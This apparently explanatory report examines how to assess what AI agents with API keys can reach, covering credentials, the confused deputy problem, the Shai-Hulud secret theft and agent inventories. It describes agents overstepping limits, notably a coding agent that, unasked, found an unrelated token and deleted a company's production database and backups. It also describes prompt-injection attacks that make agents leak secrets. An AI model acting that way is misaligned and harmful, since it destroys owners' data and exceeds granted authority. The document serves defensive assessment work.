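# Assessing what AI agents with API keys and internal access can reach

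## What an agent's exposure is

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out with tools over several steps. Organisations use agents to answer customers, manage calendars, draft documents, and write and release software. Nearly all of this work takes place in other systems, such as databases, mailboxes, code repositories and cloud accounts, which the agent accesses with credentials. A credential, or secret, is anything that proves an identity to a system, such as a password, access token, session cookie, private key or API key (a string of characters that a program sends with its requests).

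An agent's exposure is everything it could reach with the credentials and connections available to it, and the ways someone or something could misuse that access. This includes anything the agent could open using what it finds along the way. Exposure is often far wider than the access the agent's job requires.

### From a prompt to a principal

Suppose an online shop runs an agent whose only job is to write a summary of the week's sales every Monday. The language model only produces text, so it cannot open the shop's database itself. Instead it writes a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the values to run it with, here a query for last week's orders. A separate program reads the call and runs it on a host, which may be a machine, a container (a sealed-off environment for one program) or a build runner (a machine that compiles and tests code automatically). The program attaches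 a credential to the query and sends both to the database server. The server checks the credential, looks up the principal it belongs to, and runs the query if that principal has permission. The program then passes the rows back to the model, which may write another call.

A principal is the user, service account or role to which a system attributes a request. A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. Which principal the server records depends on whose credential the program attached. If the shop's manager lent the agent her login, the log will show her name. The server receives the same text whether she types the query, the agent writes it, or a thief runs it at home with a copied password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards institute, gives the general reason, which is that static API keys and bearer tokens do not prove who is calling.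 A bearer token is a credential that works for whoever holds it.

Better proof of identity would close only part of this gap. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which every identity check succeeds. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes that request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the limit that it may only read. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. Nothing in the call shows that the request came from a stranger's email.

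Some arrangements put another program between the agent and the systems it uses. An MCP server offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections, and often has its own credentials. A credential broker adds the credential to the agent's request outside the agent's view, so the agent never holds it. Either one can keep a database password off the agent's host, but the agent can still do whatever the tool or broker allows.

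### Kinds of credential

Credentials differ in how long they last, how much they open, and whether a copy works from somewhere else, which security people call replay.

| Kind | Lifetime | Scope | Use from another machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Until someone revokes it, often years | Often the whole service | Works, unless the provider limits the key to certain addresses |
| Short-lived access token | Minutes or hours | The permissions its issuer attached to it | Works until expiry, unless the issuer tied it to one client |
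| Refresh token | Often days or months | New access tokens, within the original grant | Often works; some issuers also demand the client's own credential |
| SSH key, for logging in to remote machines and code repositories | No expiry by default | Whatever the account at the far end may do | A copied private key works, unless a passphrase or an address limit protects it |
| Cloud role | The role persists; credentials issued for it usually last hours | Whatever policies the owner attached to the role | The temporary credentials often work until expiry |

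A refresh token is used to get new access tokens, so having each access token expire within the hour does little to stop a thief who has the refresh token. With a cloud role, the program on the cloud machine stores no key. It instead sends a request to the metadata service, an address inside the machine that provides information, and often temporary credentials, to programs running there. An agent that can send a request to that address may get the credentials too.

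Some providers let the owner narrow an API key's access, so NIST is too sweeping when it describes API keys as giving broad access with no way to set finer limits. Broad access is still a sensible assumption for any key whose settings nobody has checked.

The main technical defence against replay is to tie the token to its user. IDPro, an association of identity professionals, distinguishes bearer tokens from client-bound tokens, which are cryptographically linked to one client. NIST describes a similar technique for login sessions, in which the browser proves that it holds a secret and may keep that secret in protected storage, where it is harder for malware to copy. In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Binding helps against a thief who has copied a token, but it doesn't stop an agent from misusing the token on the host where it belongs.

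### Intended, granted, reachable, used

People often say "the agent has access to the orders table" and leave open which of four things they mean.

The access intended is what the job needs. For the shop's agent, that is reading last week's orders.

Granted access is what somebody configured. The shop's developer was in a hurry and reused an existing database account that can read and change every table, including customer addresses. Granted access still needs to be checked against effective permission, which is what the agent can do once all grants, limits and denials are combined. If a separate server rule forbids deletion, the account cannot delete anything, even if its own entry lists that permission.

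The agent can also reach things that nobody gave it access to. A settings file from an abandoned project is on the same host, and it contains an API key for the cloud storage where the shop keeps its backups. The agent's program can read the file, so the agent could delete the backups. They are part of its direct reach, which is the data, actions and systems it can get to with what it holds or can read at the start. If one of the backups contains a key for the shop's payment provider, the payment account is part of the agent's transitive reach, which is its direct reach plus everything it can get to by using what it reached first. Vendors often call this the blast radius.

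The access used is what the logs show, and here they show one query on one table every Monday.

The forgotten settings file is a small case of credential sprawl, the build-up of credentials and copies of them in places nobody tracks. The database account, which has more access than it needs, violates least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. Computer scientists have held this principle since the 1970s. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) says companies settled for granting access by role because nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text that a machine can process, so software could work out the permissions each time. The paper also argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable it becomes. That seems right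 unless another copy has been left where the agent can reach it, as in the shop.

Identities can hold far more permissions than they use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of several cloud platforms, in which identities used 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more privilege than they needed. Neither figure is about AI agents in particular, and security vendors have a commercial interest in striking numbers. Still, the explanation offered for why the excess persists is plausible: the people and programs that hold it rarely use it, so it causes no noticeable trouble.

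Agents may upset that arrangement. In tests across 544 scenarios, which *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* also cites, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases, even though a less privileged one would have worked. A log that shows little access is therefore poor evidence that an agent can reach little. The shop's agent has read only one table for months, but a slightly different request could lead it to read the others.

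### Three questions that do not answer each other

An assessment has to establish which credentials the agent can read on its host, what data and actions each one gives access to, and which systems the host can contact. Each of these should be checked directly rather than inferred from the others.

The list of credentials is the usual favourite, because software can search a disk for things that look like keys. But two keys of identical appearance may open a public weather feed and the company's payroll. A key without a network route also opens nothing: if the shop's firewall blocks egress, which is network traffic that leaves the agent's host, to the storage provider, the agent cannot touch the backups with the key it found. (A thief who copies the key to another machine can, so the key still counts for something.)

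Testing the network alone fails in the opposite direction, because a route may need no key. Many internal systems respond to anyone who connects from inside the office network. The metadata service complicates this because an agent that can reach it can get a key from it. Permissions are set in the remote systems, so searching the host won't reveal them. The findings on keys, routes and permissions have to be combined, and the rule for combining them belongs with the map of reach.

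### How reach becomes loss

Reach by itself harms nobody. It turns into loss in three main ways, which call for different defences.

One is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. A customer of the shop could type some into the comment field of an order, which the agent will read on Monday. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other national cyber agencies, gives the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

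An agent can also overreach without an attacker. NIST warns that agents with broad instructions may try several paths to a goal, use unexpected tools or data, and delete whole datasets or codebases by mistake. Even under strict limits, an agent may find an orphaned credential and use it to gain further access. An agent's deletion of data at the software company PocketOS shows that the risk is real. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which turns off security updates because they cause restarts.

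Someone can also copy an agent's credentials from its host and use them elsewhere, which *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists as token theft and replay. This can happen even if the agent does nothing wrong or is not running. The exposure comes from storing keys on the machine so that the agent can work, and NIST notes that such keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. Training a model to resist planted instructions does not prevent this. Because a stolen credential looks like any other when it is used, some defenders plant a decoy credential that has no legitimate use, so that any use of it raises an alert.

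### The confused deputy

Planted instructions work so well on agents because of a problem much older than language models. Norm Hardy named it in a 1988 paper, and *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells his example. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user ran it and gave the name of a billing file in that directory as the place to put debugging output. The compiler then used its own permission to overwrite the file, which the user had no permission to change.

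*Proof-of-Continuity* defines a confused deputy formally. Priv(X) is the set of privileges that X holds, each a pair (o, r) of an object o and a right r over it. A confused deputy occurs when a user U sends a request to a deputy D, and the request causes D to exercise a privilege (o, r) that is in Priv(D) but not in Priv(U).

The agencies' guidance applies the idea to purchasing. An organisation deploys an agent to approve procurement and write to vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Here U is the attacker, who isn't authorised to approve payments,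 and D is the procurement agent, which is. A trusted agent performed every logged action, so the audit logs look legitimate and the attack takes longer to detect.

The tool in this story was low-risk on its own. A reviewer who graded each component separately would have passed it and missed that anyone who controlled it could steer an agent with access to the company's money.

Sometimes the person misusing the deputy is a colleague. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access for administrative work, provides the salaries. Checking each request against the employee's permissions instead of the agent's would prevent this. It would help little in the case of the inbox of invoices, where the user may well have the right to make payments and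 the request came from someone else's email.

Agents also make worse deputies than compilers do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, that authority passes through a chain of people, sub-agents and services, and that hostile requests arrive as ordinary content in documents or messages. Nobody can list in advance the wordings that will succeed. A prudent assessor therefore counts everything the agent can do, including what it would probably refuse.

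### The agencies' advice and current practice

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on 1 May. The other signatories are the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest that cutting back a low-value process may carry less risk than handing it to an agent.

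Software development already looks different. NIST says that enterprises are deploying agents rapidly, and that agents for work such as programming commonly run on a person's own computer with that person's account and entitlements. Such an agent can impersonate the developer and act with the developer's access. Some developers can release code to customers or read live data, which is not low-risk. Few companies seem likely to withdraw their coding agents because of the guidance. They could more easily follow the advice against broad access, but a company can't tell whether it complies until it knows what its agents can reach.

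Standards for agent identity and authorization are at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, proposed a project to adapt existing identity standards so that access systems could distinguish agents from humans and link an agent's actions to the person who delegated them. One standard it considers is OAuth, in which a system issues tokens for delegated access. The Model Context Protocol already relies on OAuth. The paper consists mostly of questions, and a central one is how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, which actions it will need. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, from the conference Identiverse. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since published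 a summary of the comments and is still taking more on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where "SI", for super intelligence, has replaced "AI".

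## How scattered credentials lead to harm

A real case closely resembles the forgotten settings file in the shop example. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database), a coding agent deleted the company's live database. It used a token that nobody had given it for the job. Malware can steal the same kind of credential from a machine without an agent's help, and agents have begun to leave new credentials where strangers can find them.

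### The deletion at PocketOS

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with the cloud provider Railway.

The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch (Crane doesn't say which credentials failed to match). It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a storage disk, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token so that Railway's command-line tool could add and remove web domains. The agent attached it to one request to Railway's API, the interface through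 which programs send Railway commands. All this took nine seconds, and Railway deleted both the volume, which held production data (the live records of paying customers), and its backups.

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) includes his 27 April message that Railway had recovered the data.

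Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. It adds that the agent treated deletion as a step towards fixing something unrelated, though Abdelwahab may have that from Crane. Crane is the only source for the staging task, the mismatch, the unrelated file, the token's original purpose and the nine seconds. Press reports such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data* retell his post, so they add no independent support.

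Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and published the reply as a confession. According to the reply, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and had broken its rules. This is weak evidence of what led to the request, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards, in response to a question. The rule quoted in the reply forbids destructive commands to git, the program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a cloud volume isn't a git command, so the rule may not have covered it.

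Crane says that every Railway token can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that the token in this case covered the whole account, the widest of several options, and that PocketOS could have used one limited to a single workspace or project. He concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway seems to be right that narrower tokens existed, but as Abdelwahab describes them, they restrict where a token works without restricting what it can do there. A token confined to the production project might still have deleted the production volume.

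They also disagree about the backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Crane had no way of knowing this, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything.

Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used the API, which deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to API deletions. An assessor who searched the developer's machine would have found the token, but would not have learned from the search that it gave access to the whole account or that API deletions had no delay.

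### How readily agents go beyond the task

Researchers have deliberately produced behaviour similar to that in the PocketOS case. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) defines an overeager agent as one that completes a harmless request but also does things nobody authorised. In one test, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. A cautious agent would delete the obvious rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four agents tested also deleted an old settings file that held the only copy of the production credentials.

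Agents can also expose credentials when they move data. *SNARE* (2026) includes a data migration task in which the agent should refer to production credentials only through environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. All four agent and model pairings shown for that task leaked the credentials. Across the benchmark, 19.51% of harmless tasks led to some unauthorised action.

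That percentage is not a rate for everyday work. The scenarios are built around 24 known kinds of overeager behaviour, and the benchmark software keeps a running estimate of which combinations produce the most violations and runs those more often. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it raises the average.

*Overeager Coding Agents* warns that if a test prompt spells out what the agent may touch, the agent can match its actions against that text instead of working out the limits itself. An agent that passes such a test may do worse in an ordinary job, where the user rarely lists the files and tokens that are off limits.

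*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes the experiment closest to PocketOS. The agent tries to open a pull request, which is a proposal to change a project's code, and the server rejects its credential. The audit then checks whether the agent acts under somebody else's identity. Using another person's credential counts against the agent, even if the attempt fails, and so does installing it where a later command will pick it up. Finding the credential doesn't count against the agent, nor does using or installing it if the user has named it and told the agent to go ahead. The auditors hope the agent will report the problem and stop.

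These rules also let an agent use any other valid credential of the person it works for. Crane created the Railway token himself, so if he was also running the agent, it stayed within his own credentials and the deletion might not count as a violation. The trouble at PocketOS came from a token that belonged to the right person but was meant for another purpose. An assessor should look for such tokens as well as for borrowed identities.

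### What malware took from 6,943 machines

In November 2025, attackers planted malicious code in packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software, in a campaign known as Shai-Hulud 2. The code ran whenever a developer or an automated build installed an infected package. It copied the machine's environment variables, searched the disk for secrets, and uploaded the results to public GitHub repositories that it created with stolen GitHub tokens. It spread further by using stolen npm tokens to publish infected versions of the victims' own packages.

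Security companies could study the stolen data because it was public. GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked secrets, analysed 20,649 of the repositories as they stood on 24 November. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) traces the data to 6,943 machines. The averages in the table were calculated by division.

| | Total | Average per machine |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of a secret, counting every copy | 294,842 | 42.5 |
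| Unique secrets | 33,185 | 4.8 |
| Unique secrets still valid when tested | 3,760 | 0.5 |

About 11% of the unique secrets still worked when tested. More had probably worked when the malware took them, since some victims had revoked theirs before the test.

None of these averages describes a typical machine. GitGuardian counted each secret once, no matter how many machines it was on. If ten build runners hold the same five keys, the data contains ten machines and five unique secrets, an average of half a secret per machine, although every runner holds five. The 4.8 average therefore underestimates how many different secrets one machine held.

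The secrets were also spread very unevenly. In the chart on GitGuardian's web page for the report, 3,869 machines (56%) held at most about ten secrets, while 405 held more than 100. Those 405 machines account for over 40,000 secrets, more than the 33,185 unique ones in the data set, so the chart must count some secrets more than once, either for every copy or for every machine that holds them. The web page gives the share of machines with more than ten secrets as 44%, which agrees with the chart, but the report itself gives about 30%, which is roughly the share with more than 20.

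The best-known finding, that each live secret appeared in about eight places, has a similar complication. The report says these places were all on the same machine, such as shell profiles, build outputs and the caches of programming tools. GitGuardian's original analysis from November gives the same average without the words "on the same machine". It also explains that when the malware found no GitHub token on a victim's machine, it used one taken from an earlier victim, which left copies of the same tokens in many repositories. The average of eight may include some of those copies.

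GitGuardian calls each copy of a key an independent vector for theft. Extra copies make little difference to malware that searches the entire disk, because it needs only one. They matter more with an agent that reads a few folders as it works, since more copies make it more likely that the agent will come across one. They also make cleanup unreliable, because deleting the copy in a settings file leaves the ones in the caches. Revoking the key at the service that issued it disables every copy.

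The figures come from machines that installed infected JavaScript packages, so they are weak evidence about an accountant's laptop or a company that writes no software. The theft was also incomplete. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) reports that the malware never delivered any of the cloud secrets it was meant to collect, probably because an error with one cloud provider stopped the collection for all of them. GitGuardian adds that the malware didn't look in the folders where agents keep their memory. Nobody recorded which machines ran agents. The data is still relevant to agents because an agent running under a developer's account can usually read the same files as malware running under that account.

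Wiz, a cloud security company, worked from the raw results of the malware's disk search, which contained many false positives. It counted up to 400,000 unique secrets but could verify only about 2.5% of them. More than half of the verified secrets were short-lived signed tokens, most of which expired within a week or so. Only 25 of those tokens still worked by 1 December.

### Laptops or build runners

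Published estimates of the share of compromised machines that were build runners appear to conflict. GitGuardian first reported that about 20% were GitHub runners, and later reported that 59% were build runners. Wiz found that 23% of infections were on developers' machines, so up to 77% could have been on runners.

Part of the explanation is that companies also use runners other than GitHub's, such as those from Jenkins and GitLab. But that can't explain all of it, because Wiz found GitHub's to be far more common than the others. Wiz and GitGuardian also counted different things. Wiz counted infections, using about 24,000 files of environment variables, of which only half were unique, and a runner that builds the same project several times a day can appear repeatedly. GitGuardian counted machines, but many runners are containers that exist for a single job, so the total also depends on whether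 two jobs count as one machine or two. Both companies inferred the type of machine from its environment variables, and neither has published a reconciliation of the figures.

In both broader counts, most of the affected machines were not personal computers. An assessment that covers only developers' laptops would miss the runners, which often hold credentials that belong to a whole team.

According to Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0*, the malware stole a GitHub token with administrator rights over the code of Trust Wallet, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet. It also stole the company's credentials for publishing its browser extension in the Chrome Web Store, which let the attackers replace the extension without breaking into anyone's wallet software. On 25 December, Trust Wallet reported that $7 million had been stolen from its users through a malicious update to the extension.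 The company later said it had high confidence that the incident was likely related to Shai-Hulud 2.

### When the attacker uses the agent to search

Attackers have also used victims' own AI agents to search for credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 attack on users of Nx, a tool for building software. Malicious versions of the package ran AI command-line tools already on the machines and had them look for secrets. The attackers got 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines.

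A planted instruction can make an agent leak private data without any malware on the host. In a 2026 case that Ganesan calls Comment and Control, an attacker wrote instructions into the title of a pull request. Several coding agents running on build runners followed them and leaked the project's secrets through the code-hosting site itself. The secrets were in the agents' environment whether or not the task required them. In a 2025 attack, a malicious issue, which is a bug report or request on a project's page, led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent needed only one token, which gave access to every repository the user could reach.

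*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examines text on GitHub that is hidden from human readers and addressed to AI, and classes 43 cases as attacks. About 19 of these (44%) aimed to steal the agent's secrets. One was disguised as an update to the instructions of an agent that labels issues, and told it to contact an outside server and print its environment variables. Some of the 43 may be researchers' probes, which the study includes because a successful probe can also collect real secrets. Far more of the hidden text was defensive, such as a request that any automated agent add three robot emojis to its title.

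### How agents add to the supply

Using agents also increases the number of credentials, because each tool an agent uses may need its own. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 88% required credentials and 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth.

Setup guides often show users insecure ways to store API keys. GitGuardian found that guides for popular MCP servers put the key in the configuration file, and examples for the PostgreSQL database include the username and password. Developers then upload the file with the rest of their code. In 2025, GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 worked when it tested them. Google API keys made up 19% of the working ones, and PostgreSQL connection details 14%, or roughly 300. Several other common kinds were keys for web search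 services, which a thief could use to run up a bill but would learn little about the company from.

The 24,008 secrets are less than 0.1% of the 28.65 million new secrets that GitGuardian found on public GitHub that year. But the smaller count excludes configuration files that stayed on private machines, which agents running on those machines can read.

GitGuardian also looked at commits, which are saved sets of changes to code. It could identify those made with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, because the agent normally adds a line naming itself as co-author. In 2025, 3.2% of these commits contained a leaked secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. There are several reasons to be careful with this comparison, which people have quoted as proof that AI-written code leaks secrets twice as often.

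Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for human commits. GitGuardian links the fall to the release of a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in late September, or to changes in how people worked with it. Yet GitGuardian still writes in the report's summary, in the present tense, that developers who use Claude Code leak secrets at twice the baseline rate. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the yearly rate of 3.2% is higher than the peak month's 3.1%. GitGuardian sells secret detection, and the report ends with an offer of a free trial.

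Commit size also explains some of the gap. From April onwards, Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines as other commits, and longer commits have more room for mistakes. Since they also had twice as many leaks, the rate per line may have been about the same. The report is inconsistent on whether the size difference lasted until December. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a separate study of coding agents on GitHub, also found that AI-assisted commits tend to add more lines, and that the very largest commits were almost twice as common among them.

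GitGuardian cautions that developers still play a part in these leaks, since they decide what to accept and upload and can override a warning. That is fair, but the co-author line doesn't show whether anyone read the change first, and a developer who approves everything an agent proposes has only nominal control.

Approving an agent's command can even cause the leak. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports on an investigation by the security company Apiiro. Claude Code prompts the user for approval before it runs certain commands. If the user chooses not to be prompted again, it saves the approved command, including any password in it. Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets that had ended up in 1,994 public repositories this way, including database passwords and SSH credentials. The developers probably didn't think of approving a command as storing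 a secret.

Credentials can also leak through skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that teach an agent a particular job. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) defines a leak as the exposure of a credential to any recipient or channel that the skill neither declares nor needs for its stated function. This definition covers accidental exposure as well as theft. A skill's scripts can use the credentials stored on the machine, and the model reads its instructions, so a reviewer who checks only the code or only the text may miss a leak that depends on both. For example, a script that logs an API key for debugging may be harmless until the instructions tell the agent to post the log somewhere.

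Some agents publish credentials directly. In January 2026 the personal assistant OpenClaw, then called Moltbot, became very popular, and within days GitGuardian had found more than 180 secrets in workspaces that its users had made public. One token gave access to all of a healthcare firm's documentation, and another set of credentials gave full control of a financial company's server cluster.

Many of the same assistants posted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched nine days of posts and comments from 27,269 agents and found 572 strings that looked like API keys, posted by 101 agents (0.4%). The researchers matched patterns and didn't test the keys, so some may be placeholders, inventions or bait. Repetition may also inflate the count, because about half of all comments on the site were exact duplicates. The number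 of agents that posted a working key could be well below 101, but even one working key is a problem for its owner because anyone can read the site and copy the key.

### How often this leads to loss

Nobody has good figures on how often an agent's access leads to a loss. An estimate would need the number of agents that can reach a live credential, how long they ran, and the losses that followed. The existing evidence covers only parts of this. The Shai-Hulud 2 data includes the number of credentials on machines but, apart from a few cases like Trust Wallet, not which ones thieves later used. The benchmarks measure how often agents misbehave in scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour.

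Lists of incidents don't show how often these failures happen. Ganesan chose five for his paper because analysts had discussed them in public and each illustrated a different kind of failure, so they are useful for understanding how things go wrong. The public knows about PocketOS because its founder wrote a long, angry post. Many companies would have restored the backup and kept quiet, and others may not know that they have lost anything. Public reports therefore probably understate the number of losses and give disproportionate attention to the dramatic ones.

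It is also hard to say how much of the risk comes from the agent. Shai-Hulud 2 would have stolen the credentials on the same machines even if no agent had ever run on them. At PocketOS, the token was already in a file, and a careless employee or a thief could have used it to delete the same volume. But the agent looked for a token without being asked and used it within seconds. Measuring how much risk agents add would require comparing similar machines with and without them over a long period.

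For now, an assessor who puts a probability on such a loss is mostly guessing. It is much easier to establish what a particular token allows. PocketOS could have found out at any time before April that its domain token could delete production data, without estimating how likely an agent was to use the token.

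## Finding the agents and the identity each one runs under

Few companies have a complete list of their agents. In an autumn 2025 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of agents and another 32% had less current records. (Strata Identity, an identity software company, paid for the survey.) An assessment therefore usually begins with a search for the agents. An assessor who looked for credentials first would find keys without knowing which agents could read them.

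### Deciding what to count

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) counts both a home-made script of a few dozen lines and a commercial coding assistant as agents. A chatbot that only answers questions doesn't count until someone connects it to a mailbox.

The assessor also has to decide what counts as one agent. Microsoft Defender, which looks for agents on company computers, counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one. If a developer runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, Defender lists one agent. That keeps the inventory short, but each project can have its own MCP servers, and so its own credentials, so an assessor who counts this way should list the projects under each entry. It also helps to agree in advance whether to include contractors' laptops and test systems, and which date the count applies to.

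### Where to look

Agents turn up in several places, and each has its own gaps.

| Place to look | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Program and configuration folders on laptops and servers | Installed products and their settings | Many home-made scripts, agents inside containers, and agents that run only in the cloud |
| Build pipelines | Agents named in the files that tell build runners what to do | Agents started by a script, if the file names only the script |
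| Third-party applications authorised in the identity provider, the service that manages staff logins | Outside services that staff have connected to company accounts | Agents that use an API key or a person's existing login |
| Administration pages of office and customer software | Agents that come with the product or that staff have built in it | Agents built anywhere else |
| Registered MCP servers | Shared tools and, if the servers keep logs, the agents that call them | Servers a developer added to a single project, and agents that don't use MCP |
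| Bills from model providers | Teams and API keys that pay for a model | Personal subscriptions, models running on the company's own machines, and models bought through a cloud provider or reseller |
| Network logs | Connections to known model services | Local models, laptops away from the office network, and often the program that made the connection |

Most scanning products look for named programs. Defender covers a fixed list of agents, and only on Windows devices the company has enrolled. Microsoft also offers a combined inventory that adds agents built with its own cloud tools and on some competitors' platforms, but it too is limited to supported products.

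A home-made agent is harder to find because it has no product name or installer. On a test computer, Canale and Soulis found six kinds of evidence of Claude Code, including its folders, an editor extension and traces of recent activity. A short Python script that behaved the same way left only two: a connection to a model provider and the shell program in which it ran commands.

Software that looks for such a script by its behaviour can mistake ordinary developer tools for one, because they also hold a connection to a remote service and run commands at the same time when they download and install a package. Canale and Soulis tested this with harmless programs that behaved just like agents but connected to a service unrelated to AI. Two detection rules based only on behaviour flagged every one of these programs. The researchers' own detector, which also checks which service a program connects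 to, flagged none. The test used 12 artificial agents on one computer, and the researchers were testing a detector they had built, so the results are better evidence that harmless programs can trigger the behavioural rules than of how well the detector would work in a company.

A scan for running agents can also miss those that run only intermittently. An agent that ran on and off appeared in only about one scan in three. The shop's sales agent works for a few seconds every Monday, so an hourly scan would almost always miss it. The server's list of scheduled tasks would show it on any day.

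Finding agents through network logs depends on recognising the names of services. According to Canale and Soulis, Microsoft's tool for analysing web traffic can discover only the applications in its catalogue of more than 31,000. A developer can also reach a model through a relay with an unfamiliar name, which passes requests to the provider.

Developers often log their agents' model calls for debugging, so those logs are another place to look for agents. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes software that compares the systems sending such logs with the company's register. If a system isn't in the register, the software creates an entry and flags it for an administrator to review. It can't find an agent whose developer never turned logging on.

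### The record for each agent

After finding an agent, the assessor records the facts that determine its exposure. The record for the shop's sales agent might look like this.

| Field | Entry for the sales agent | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The shop's manager | Ask her whether she accepts the role |
| Purpose | Summarise last week's orders | The owner and the agent's instructions |
| Host | The office server | The scan or the scheduled task |
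| Operating-system user | The developer's own account | The scheduled task |
| Principals it acts as | A database account that can change every table | The credentials in its configuration |
| Tools | Database queries and commands on the server | Its settings and MCP configuration |
| Untrusted material it reads | Comments that customers type into orders | The data each tool returns |
| Sub-agents it can start | None | Its settings and logs |
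| Human approval | None before it acts; the manager reads the summary | Its settings |

The operating-system user an agent runs as determines which files it can read on its host, while its principals determine what other systems let it do. An agent runs as one operating-system user at a time but may act as several principals, such as one in the database and another in the mail system.

The approval entry should list the actions that a person must approve. "A person supervises the agent" could mean that someone approves every command or that someone reads the results days later. The agent's settings are a better source for this than anyone's memory. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) examined the files that four coding agents leave on a computer and found settings that show whether the user must approve sensitive actions, which projects the agent trusts and which MCP servers it can use.

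The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies note that some agents create sub-agents without a person's involvement. The record should therefore show whether a sub-agent receives the credentials of the agent that created it. If nobody knows the answer to this or any other field, "unknown" is a useful entry because it marks what the assessor needs to investigate.

### The same agent under three accounts

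Suppose the shop tries running its sales agent in different ways, with the same model and instructions each time.

Under the manager's personal account, the agent can read her documents and probably her browser's saved sessions, which would let it act as her in other systems.

The developer then moves the agent to a shared service account, which the invoicing program and the nightly backup also use. The agent can no longer read the manager's documents, but it can now read whatever invoicing and backups need. The logs show the same account whichever program acted. If the shop disables the account to shut the agent out, the other two programs stop as well.

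Finally, the developer puts the agent in a container, where it can read only the files inside and any folders the developer has shared with it. The forgotten settings file with the storage key is now out of reach, unless it is in one of the shared folders. But the container doesn't limit the agent's database permissions. If the developer copies the old database password into the container, the agent can still change every table. It needs its own database account, with permission only to read orders.

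Shared accounts seem to be common, though surveys don't show how many agents use them. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on a Cloud Security Alliance survey with 228 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Asked how an agent's identity is "typically represented when it performs an action", 43% chose a shared or generic service account, 36% a dedicated identity, and 31% a human user's identity.

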